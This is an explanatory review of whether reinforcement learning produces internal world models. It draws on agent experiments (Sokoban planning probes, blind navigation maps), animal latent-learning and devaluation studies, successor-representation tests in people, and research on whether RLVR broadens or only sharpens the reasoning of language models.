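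An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always choosing the same arm, but the one tested did worse because it often failed to choose an arm before time ran out. On the first visit to the fork, before an agent had tried going up or down, the controls could not be identified from any agent's internal state. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and returned, they could be identified almost perfectly. No agent could meet the theorem's strict standard in ForkWorld, because it has to guess when it first reaches the fork. The experiment illustrates the argument on later visits.

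These agents learned from reward alone to remember a fact about their environment that the reward did not contain. They must also have used it, because on a second visit to the fork they had no other information about which way to go. The evidence that they predicted the next cell is weaker, because a separate program made the predictions, and these were worse for the agent that identified the controls perfectly than for the other recurrent agent.

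### Probes and plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. They trained it for 250 million steps, using a recurrent architecture called DRC that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent has no explicit model of the game. Earlier researchers had found that DRC agents play better when they get extra computation before moving, which suggests planning, but a complicated set of learned habits might have the same effect.

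Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. For each square of the board, they looked for information about the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Neither direction is visible on the board, and the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished the episode.

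They looked for this information with linear probes. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each list by the network's activations, adds up the products and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose two activations have values 1 and 3, and the weights are (2, 0) for "left" and (0, 1) for "right". The totals are 2 for left and 3 for right, so the probe picks "right". The smaller probes in the Sokoban study used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer and chose among five answers, the four directions and "never", so each probe had 160 weights.

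A probe can mislead if it works out the answer itself. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the raw board, and these performed far worse than the probes trained on the agent's activations. They weighted each possible answer equally when scoring the probes, because otherwise a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. Giving a probe the activations for neighbouring squares as well made little difference, so the agent evidently keeps the information about each square at the corresponding position in its network.

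When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they changed as the network computed. In one example, the agent begins with a short route that is blocked and replaces it with a longer one. In others, it extends a path forwards from a box, backwards from a target, or in several places at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that runs from both ends in parallel. Most of the case that the agent evaluates its plans depends on selected examples like these, which are weaker evidence than the probe scores.

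Altering the plans can test whether they affect the agent's behavior. In the two-number example, adding the weights for "left" to the activations changes them from (1, 3) to (3, 3). The totals become 6 and 3, and the probe's output changes to "left". If the agent uses the same information as the probe, its behavior should change to match. Bush and colleagues intervened on the plan representations inside their network and report that they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

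Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning. They argue that anyone who assumes an agent will respond sensibly when its internal model is altered is already assuming that it has a causal model of the world. Bush and colleagues avoid this problem because they tested whether the agent responded sensibly instead of assuming it would. The result could have been negative. In the earlier example with the coloured light, the second agent contained a readable value for the colour, but flipping it had no effect.

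The Sokoban agent gives stronger evidence than the theorem can that an internal state is used as a representation, but what it represents is narrower. The arrows predict what will happen to the boxes if the agent carries out its plan, rather than what every action would do in every state. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, since the agent has only one kind of goal and a stuck box in Sokoban makes some states permanently unreachable. The architecture also made a square-by-square plan easy to store and improve, because the designers gave the network a grid of activations that matched the board and several rounds of computation before each move. Reward then led the network to use that structure for plans, although nothing in the training explicitly required this.

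### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to move through simulated copies of real houses to a point given by its coordinates, for example 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The agents could not see, hear or touch anything, but a sensor reported their position and heading relative to the start. At each step they could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Their memory was a standard recurrent network with no map-like structure. The reward depended on progress towards the goal and on reaching it.

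Unlike the desert ant, these agents did not have to keep a running sum of their movements, because they had the sensor. But they did have to deal with walls they could not perceive. They reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses they had never visited. Their routes were far from the shortest, scoring 62.9 per cent on a measure that combines success with path length. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46 per cent on the same measure, even when the researchers told it at each wall whether to go left or right.

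The agents also tended to follow walls. They had no collision sensor, but they could have learned to detect collisions because a blocked step forward changes an agent's position less than usual. A linear probe on an agent's memory predicted with 98 per cent accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Using only 10 of the 3,072 values in memory was enough for 96 per cent.

To find out how far back the memory reached, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at each step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Because the experiment changed the agents' memory directly, it shows that they relied on events from hundreds of steps earlier. It doesn't show what they remembered about those events,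 since shortening the memory removes everything before the cutoff.

Wijmans and colleagues investigated what the agents' memory contained with a version of an experiment by Emil Menzel. Menzel had someone carry a chimpanzee around while hiding food, and when the chimpanzee was free to collect the food, it took shortcuts instead of retracing the route. In their version, one blind agent travelled from a start to a target, and the researchers then transferred its final memory to a second agent. The second agent did far better with this memory than without it, both on the same journey and on the journey back. It usually left out the first agent's detours and dead ends. The researchers could also decode from the memory a detailed map of which parts of the house were free to walk through.

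The second agent did not repeat the first agent's movements and could also travel in the opposite direction, so a stored list of those movements would not explain these results. But the shortcuts do not require a complete map from which the agent works out a better path. Wijmans and colleagues found that the memory drops excursions that did not help the agent reach its goal, and they think this partly explains the shortcuts. If the memory keeps only the useful part of the route, an agent that follows it will skip the rest. The second agent was a separate network, so its success shows that the memory contains usable information about the house, while the experiments with shortened memory show that the first agent depended on remembering its past. Changing one wall in the first agent's memory and seeing whether the agent goes around it would connect the two findings more directly.

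The result is still hard to describe as just a set of strengthened responses. The network's weights had been trained by reward in other houses and did not change during the test. The agent held what it learned about a new house in its activations, after a single journey. It had learned from reward how to collect and use information about places where it had never been rewarded.

### Good performance without a general model

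Success at a task does not always require an internal model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula was not Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned ways to continue orbits without learning the law that produces them all.

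These findings do not contradict the theorem. The network learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, not from reward, and it had no goals. Vafa and colleagues also set a different standard. A system that correctly predicts the next position of every planet has a world model as Richens and colleagues define it, at least for the solar systems on which its predictions hold. Vafa and colleagues required more than correct transition probabilities. They wanted to know whether the network had also found the underlying law and could apply it to a new task.

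Reward can also produce narrow competence. Wijmans and colleagues trained another blind agent in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from one episode to the next. It memorized the shortest paths and never learned to follow walls. It reached its goal in every episode in that house but in none when tested elsewhere.

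## Whether a system can use what it was never rewarded for

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether animals have limits like those of the blind agent trained in a single house. They let an animal learn, then change what is worth doing. If reward has only strengthened particular responses, the animal should keep making them until new results weaken them. If it has learned where things are, or what its actions lead to, it may change its behaviour at once.

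### Rats that explored without food

Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea of latent learning in 1929, after experiments with rats that had explored a maze before there was any food in it. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran the best-known version in 1930. Their maze had 14 T-shaped units, each with a blind alley, and each rat made one run a day. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, a second group never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

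Macmillan's textbook summary, *Latent Learning*, covers 17 days of Tolman and Honzik's experiment. The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never found any improved only slightly. The third group improved sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, this group then did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without reward but did not use that knowledge until they had a reason to.

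The simple rules for learning from reward could hardly produce such a jump. In a Q-table that starts at zero, the first rewarded run changes only the entry for the last choice before the food. The next run changes the entry before it, so the first of 14 choices stays at zero until the fourteenth rewarded run. Williams's policy-gradient rule would also have strengthened the many wrong turns that the rats still made on day 11.

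The rats may have had some reward other than food, perhaps leaving the maze, since even the group that never found food improved slightly. A behaviourist could say that this weak reward had gradually strengthened the right turns, and that food then made the rats keener to run. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes another design that is harder to explain this way. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze that contained food and water, and ignored both. When they later returned to the maze hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the appropriate place, and being keener to run would not explain how they knew which way to turn.

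### Making a reward worthless

Latent learning experiments add a reward after the animal has learned, whereas outcome devaluation experiments make an existing reward unappealing. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used outcome devaluation with rats in 1981, and *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a common form of the test. An animal learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another. In a different place, the experimenter pairs one of the flavours with illness. The animal can then press both levers again, but neither delivers pellets.

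The test depends on withholding the pellets. If the left lever still delivered the flavour paired with illness, the animal could learn by pressing it that the result had become unpleasant. Without pellets, it can avoid the left lever only by combining two things it learned separately, that this lever gives that flavour and that the flavour goes with illness. The right lever provides a comparison, because an animal that was less hungry, or discouraged by the lack of pellets, would press both levers less.

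Suppose each lever is worth 5 to the animal after training. A model-free learner has stored only those two values, not the flavours. The illness happens away from the levers and changes neither value, so the learner presses both equally. A model-based learner has stored that left gives cherry and right gives banana, with each flavour worth 5. When the illness reduces the value of cherry to 0, the value of the left lever also falls to 0.

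Animals initially pass this test, but Adams reported in 1982 that rats can stop passing it after much longer training and keep pressing for the spoiled food. Akam and colleagues explain that researchers have interpreted this as a shift from model-based to model-free control, and have found that the two kinds of behaviour need different brain regions. Skinner's description might therefore fit a rat at the end of its training even though it did not fit at the beginning, when the rat was pressing the same lever.

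A rat that fails the test may still know which flavour the lever gives. It could have stopped using that knowledge to decide whether to press, just as one of the two agents in the coloured-light example stored the colour but ignored it. Failure is therefore stronger evidence about what the rat uses than about what it has stored. The same reasoning applies when researchers change a trained language model's beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its output.

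### Three learners in one small maze

A small maze helps show what a learner must have stored to pass such tests. From the start, left leads to a middle room M1 and then to an end room T1, which gives a reward of 10. Right leads to M2 and then to T2, which gives a reward of 1. Three learners explore the maze until they know it thoroughly. For simplicity, they value later rewards as much as immediate ones. All three now go left.

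The experimenter then retrains them from M1 or M2, never from the start. In one test, called reward revaluation, the experimenter swaps the rewards, so that T1 gives 1 and T2 gives 10. In a separate test, called transition revaluation, the experimenter returns to the original maze and keeps the rewards the same but swaps the passages, so that M1 leads to T2 and M2 leads to T1. In both tests, going left from the start is now worth 1 and going right is worth 10.

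Before retraining, the Q-learning agent's entries for the start state are 10 for left and 1 for right. Retraining lowers its entry for M1 to 1 and raises its entry for M2 to 10. But the agent does not revisit the start state during retraining, so its entries there do not change, and it goes left in both tests.

The model-based learner has stored where each step leads and what reward each room gives, and it computes the values when it needs them. After the rewards change, it finds that left leads to M1 and then to T1, where the reward is now 1. After the passages change, it finds that left leads to M1 and then to T2, where the reward is 1. In both cases it goes right instead of left.

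The third learner uses the successor representation, an idea of Peter Dayan's. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how it splits the value of a state into two parts, where the learner expects to go and what it expects to find there:

value of s = sum over all states s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

R(s′) is the reward in state s′. M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ if the learner starts in s and behaves as usual, with later visits counting for less when there is a discount. To choose between actions, the learner keeps a separate row of these numbers for each action. In the maze, the row for going left from the start has a 1 for M1, a 1 for T1 and a 0 for M2 and T2. The middle rooms give no reward, so going left was originally worth 1 × 10 = 10.

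When the payoffs change, the successor learner updates R. The row for going left still correctly predicts T1 and gives a value of 1 × 1 = 1. The row for going right gives 10, so the learner goes right. When the passages change, the learner updates its rows for M1 and M2, but its rows for the start still predict that going left ends in T1. It calculates 10 for left and 1 for right, so it goes left.

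| Learner | Left and right after the payoffs change | Choice | Left and right after the passages change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 and 1 | Left | 10 and 1 | Left |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | Right | 10 and 1 | Left |
| Model-based | 1 and 10 | Right | 1 and 10 | Right |

The successor learner updates each row by moving it part of the way towards the row for the next state, so it can correct its rows for the start only by going back there. If its learning rate is 0.5, one trip in each direction after the passages change lowers the value of left to 5.5 and raises the value of right to 5.5. A second trip in each direction brings left to 3.25 and right to 7.75, so the learner now prefers right. The Q-learning agent would also need four trips.

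A Q-learning agent would not have to make those trips if it actually had the cards from Watkins and Dayan's proof for "start, left, M1" and "start, right, M2". After the retraining, it could apply its ordinary rule to them again. Using each card twice would give it 3.25 and 7.75, so it would pass both tests without visiting the start. The agent in the table therefore failed because it had nothing that connected the start with the middle rooms, not because its rule was unsuitable. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes a family of algorithms called Dyna that learn from replayed experience, and considers whether the brain does something similar.

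Latent learning alone doesn't show which of these methods an animal uses. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) simulated Tolman's experiment in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. They used a deep successor representation, in which neural networks learn the expected future visits. The agent spent 50 trials in a 14-unit maze without reward, then 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal. Once rewarded, it learned to reach the goal faster, on average over 30 simulations, than an agent rewarded from its first trial.

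Menezes and colleagues also used the model to explain why some kinds of exploration help rats more than others. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, one group explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Once there was food, the first group learned faster, although both groups did better than rats that had not explored. The simulated agents showed a similar pattern, because a successor representation counts visits under the learner's own past behaviour, so it predicts wandering if the learner wandered. A model of single steps should depend less on where each run ended, as long as the rat had tried all the passages.

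Part of this match may come from a choice in the simulation. Menezes and colleagues had the agents in the first condition replay extra experiences of staying at the goal, to imitate the time that rats spent confined in the goal box. They did not do this for the agents that explored continuously.

An agent can also have a successor representation and still be slow to adapt, depending on which part of the agent uses it. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* tested agents with two parts, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. In each of 500 sessions, a reward and a punishment swapped places. When only the critic used the successor representation, every agent reached the new reward location at least 20 times before the session ended, but 148 agents did not when only the actor used it.

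### How people do on the same tests

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people tests very like the ones in the small maze. In one experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and rated which of two starting pictures led to more reward. They then watched only the later parts of the sequences, in which the rewards or the connections between pictures had changed places, and rated the starting pictures again. Each person played 20 games: eight with changed rewards, eight with changed connections and four with no change.

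People revised their ratings after both kinds of change, but they revised them more when the rewards had changed than when the connections had. They also responded more slowly after the connections changed. With no change, their ratings stayed about the same. A pure successor learner would not have revised its ratings at all when the connections changed, and a fully model-based learner would have revised them equally in both cases. Momennejad and colleagues found that a mixture of the two fitted the results best.

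Another explanation is that people plan with a model but learn about connections more slowly than about rewards. Momennejad and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by changing only a reward, in a way that should still mislead a successor learner. Suppose M2 in the small maze also leads to a room T3, which has no reward, so the learners have always gone on to T2. During retraining, T3 gains a reward of 20. The successor learner's row for going right from the start still predicts T2, because that is where it used to go. It calculates 1 for right and 10 for left, and misses the reward in T3.

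In this experiment, 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle and made their own choices. They were more likely to change their first move after a simple change of rewards than after either of the other changes, as the successor representation predicts. The odds were about 2.2 times as high as after a change of connections, and 1.9 times as high as after the new reward that required a different choice in the middle room. Slower learning about connections would not explain the second difference.

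Each person in the castle made only one test choice under each condition, so the results cannot show whether individuals mix two methods or some people mostly plan while others mostly don't. Researchers are still comparing the explanations. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) compares the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers with those of simulated successor learners and a simulated planner that learns rewards three times as fast as connections. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that nobody knows how people acquire a successor representation, if they have one.

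### Habits that look like plans

All these tests assume that the experimenter knows what counts as a state for the learner. Akam and colleagues show how a model-free learner can look like a planner if it divides up its situation differently from the experimenter. Their example is the two-step task, which many laboratories have used to distinguish the two kinds of learning. On each trial a person chooses action A or B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30 per cent of trials each leads to the other state. The person then makes another choice and may receive a reward. The chances of reward drift over time.

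The informative trials are those where a choice leads to the less likely state. Suppose someone chooses A, reaches b by the rarer route and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because reward followed A. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because it now values b more highly and B usually leads there.

Planning brings almost no extra reward in the original task. In simulations, the best planner received a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version that rewards planning more. It has no second choice, and each choice leads to its usual state 80 per cent of the time. One state gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner received a reward on 64.9 per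 cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

This version also makes a planner easier to imitate. A model-free learner can treat the result of the last trial as a cue. It learns to choose A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. These fixed habits produce the planner's pattern on the informative trials. The imitation is imperfect because a planner's choices depend on several past trials, not just the last one.

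A more capable imitator tracks which state is currently the good one. Suppose it starts with no information and then receives a reward in a. That result has a probability of 0.8 if a is the good state and 0.2 if b is, so the learner's confidence in a rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It then lowers this to about 0.79 to allow for a 1 in 50 chance that the states have just changed places. A second reward in a raises it to about 0.94. The learner usually chooses A when a is more likely to be the good state and B when b is, without working out where either choice leads. Akam and colleagues found that it earned about as much as the planner and behaved very similarly. Fitting both models to the choices could distinguish them, but the simulations ran for 10,000 trials a session, while people typically complete about 200.

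One way to block this imitation is to change where the actions lead. Suppose a is still the good state, and the learner knows it, but A now leads to b on 80 per cent of trials. The change lowers the probability that choosing A earns a reward from 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The imitator keeps choosing A until it learns a new habit. A planner that has noticed the change chooses B, which restores the probability to 0.68. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports a version of the task with occasional reversals of this kind, which prevent a fixed habit from linking the place of the last reward to the next choice.

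Even this design might not work against a learner with enough training. It could learn to recognise four situations, according to which state is good and which way the actions lead, and acquire a habit for each. Akam and colleagues say only that the reversals make such strategies substantially more complicated. They also suggest limiting how long subjects train, since it takes many reversals to learn the regularities that the imitators exploit. Outcome devaluation is safer because an animal that has never met a spoiled flavour has had no chance to learn a habit for that case.

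Momennejad's first experiment is slightly open to this objection, because participants improved over the course of 20 games. They might have learned to reverse their preference whenever something in the middle of a sequence changed. But that rule would have worked equally well for both kinds of change, so it would not explain why people did better with one of them.

The imitator that tracks the good state also meets the earlier criteria for representation. Its confidence about which state is good depends on what has happened, it uses that confidence to choose, and it can be wrong. Akam and colleagues call this a form of world model, although it doesn't predict what each action will do. Passing a revaluation test is therefore evidence of a particular kind of knowledge, and a learner that fails one may have another kind.

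### Latent learning in artificial networks

Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks usually learn only what is relevant to the task they are training on. In their formal sketch, a training example has the form [x, t, f(x, t)], where x is an experience, such as a document or a walk through a maze, t is a task, such as a question or a destination, and f(x, t) is the correct answer or action. The same experience could also be used for another task, t′. Suppose the network has learned to do t′ from other examples, and would do it correctly if x were in its context. They claim that training on the original example will still generally not store f(x, t′) in the weights in a form the network can use later.

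Their example is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". A network trained on it with the question "Who did Plato teach?" should later be able to answer that question without the sentence in its context. With the sentence in context, it should also be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" But they predict that it will fail on this reversed question when it has to rely on its weights. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had found such failures in language models and named them the reversal curse.

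Lampinen and colleagues tested the prediction by training a transformer from scratch on 20,000 invented facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that "fep are meeker than dax". The network saw all of the facts in one direction and 19,800 of them in the other direction too, so it had ample evidence of how the reversals worked. It scored close to zero on the 200 reversals it had not seen, although it could recall the same facts in the original direction and could reverse a fact that was in its context.

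A test with codes gave the same result. The network learned 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a training exercise. The network could recite those definitions, and could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it scored close to zero on messages made of those symbols. A behaviourist could say that reciting a codebook and using it are separate responses, and that the network was trained on only one for these symbols. By Gallistel's standard, the stored information took part in too few operations to count as a symbol.

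Lampinen and colleagues then placed three to seven earlier training episodes, depending on the task, in the networks' context during both training and testing. These networks did very well on the unseen reversals and the unused codes. Neither irrelevant episodes nor training on more text at a time produced this improvement, so it came from the content of the retrieved episodes.

The networks also had to learn how to use a retrieved episode. In the main experiment, an eighth of the training examples for the reversal task showed a fact and its reversal together. Without those examples, a network with retrieval answered only about 12 per cent of the unseen reversals. With the equivalent change to the code task, the score was about 6 per cent.

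Lampinen and colleagues used oracle retrieval, which means that their program, not the network, made sure at least one relevant episode was in the context. In one of the navigation experiments, it supplied only relevant episodes, chosen from journeys in the same maze that started at or near the agent's position. The researchers say they deliberately avoided the problem of finding the right memory. The results show what a network can do with a suitable memory, but an agent that writes and retrieves its own notes also has to find the right one.

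The navigation tests were closer to Tolman's experiments. An agent could see the 5-by-5 block of squares around it and had to reach a named object in a maze containing 20 objects. During training, 15 of the objects in each maze served as destinations. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. One set of agents learned by imitating the best routes, and another learned from reward in 3,072 mazes.

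In both versions, agents with retrieval found the five unused objects significantly more often than agents without it, but still did much worse with these objects than with familiar destinations. Agents without retrieval sometimes found them too, because an agent can find an object by exploring. Among agents that learned from reward, those with retrieval had little success when there were only 100 mazes, or when each training episode had one destination instead of five.

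Only this last version tests the effect of reward, because the networks in the language-like tasks learned by predicting the next item. Training also required the agents in this version to reconstruct what they saw, which favored storing the positions of objects that never earned a reward. The agents still used those positions poorly later. The experiment had only three training runs, but its results fit those for the blind navigation agents, which held their flexible memory of a new house in their activations.

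Animals may divide the work in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering events, brings back particular experiences so that an animal can use them for a new purpose. Damage to the hippocampus prevents latent learning in some rat experiments but not others, so it is probably not the only mechanism.

Weights can sometimes support answers that no training example contained. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the network without retrieval did fairly well on unseen reversals when similar things shared similar properties. For example, a network whose training text never mentions that eagles have wings can still infer it from text about other birds. When the researchers removed most of these clues, the network's score fell. Berglund and colleagues found a case that is harder to explain this way. They trained language models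 on separate documents stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt then addressed a model as Latent's AI, it could answer in German, although no training document directly connected the company with German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations might be enough to produce this result, and that success rates in such studies are usually low.

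## What reinforcement leaves in the weights of a language model

A language model already has many abilities when reward training begins, unlike Tolman's rats, which knew nothing about the maze when they first entered it, or MENACE, which chose its moves at random in its first game. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. They can then give it problems that a program can check, such as sums or coding exercises, and reward the attempts that succeed. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It has raised models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use the ones it had.

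Many experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method in which the model tries each problem several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.4 and becomes less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens about 92 per cent of the time for a problem the model solves on 1 per cent of its attempts.

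Reward can act directly only on solutions the model already finds sometimes. It is harder to tell whether strengthening those solutions also helps with problems the model has never solved.

### One attempt and many attempts

A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts will usually look incapable if it gets only one. In 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

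1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. To estimate it, they take n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

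Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent. Its average pass@100 falls from about 93 to 50 per cent, because in 100 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would probably solve the second.

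### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the earlier versions caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

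In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on those and 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
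| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps improved results on the other problems almost as much as on the training problems, and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the others, where pass@256 fell by another 4.4. Much of the narrowing came after the model's gains had mostly stopped carrying over to other problems. The narrowing was not inevitable, since a different algorithm, Reinforce++, left pass@256 about half a point above the base model's on both sets.

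A model given enough attempts can also find the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the 2024 questions that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining questions. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six questions on which they reached a clear verdict, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's wider coverage.

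Of the 30 AIME questions, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its earlier version had missed, and missed four that the earlier version had solved. Yue and colleagues also checked, for only two problems, how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that they resembled solutions the base model already tended to write.

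Distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. The distilled model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect broader ability when training produces it, and in these experiments training with reward alone did not produce it.

Karan and Du recovered much of the benefit without any training, according to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026). They matched the performance of reward-trained models by repeatedly sampling from a base model and using its own probabilities to guide the choice. The base model must already have contained what it needed, at least for the problems they tested.

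Bangera and Gupta examined 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, saved during training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent with one attempt per problem. They then inserted mistakes into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect the mistakes from the network's activations. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked a flawed case above a sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the mistake of adding 3, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 versions, with no trend. Another probe distinguished early versions from late ones with a score of 0.93 using activations at the final answer, but could hardly distinguish them using activations at the reasoning steps.

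The information about mistakes was present in the first version and did not improve, which fits the view that reward changed how the model used it. But the first version had already been through 200 steps of reward training, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, and a probe can find information without showing whether the model uses it. Their pass@256 also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent (from 121 to 124 of the 128 problems in that part of the study), which is the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result.

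*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern, in which reward training helps when the model gets one attempt and hurts when it gets many. Training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem.

### Gains that the average hides

A steady or falling pass@256 could hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve some that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. Others that the base model had solved were no longer solved, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains.

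A model may still be able to solve a problem that it has failed in all 256 attempts. If its chance of success is 0.1 per cent per attempt, it will fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time. Training that raises the chance to 5 per cent will then seem to have created an ability, although it may have strengthened a solution that was already there. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by taking more attempts, but they can't eliminate it, because a model that gives every token some probability could in principle write any solution.

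*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. In its simplified account, the model has two ways of approaching such a problem and seldom uses the right one. Training on a limited number of attempts can settle on the wrong approach before the right one has earned a reward. Cross's learner can get stuck in the same way.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how sharpening could produce an ability that is new in practice. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the chain on about 0.004 per cent of attempts, and has a less than 1 per cent chance of completing it even once in 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the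 figure for each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the chain on 12 per cent of attempts. It can then solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before, although it was already familiar with every step. This counts as a new ability if abilities are defined by what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts, but as sharpening if they are defined by what it could possibly write.

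### Skills built from other skills

A clearer test needs problems that the model could not have met in its original training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If func_15 doubles the last letter and func_16 reverses the string, applying func_15 and then func_16 to "cat" gives "catt" and then "ttac". The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately by training it on correct worked answers with the definitions removed. They then used reward to train it on combinations of two functions, and tested it on combinations of other functions that had never appeared together in that training.

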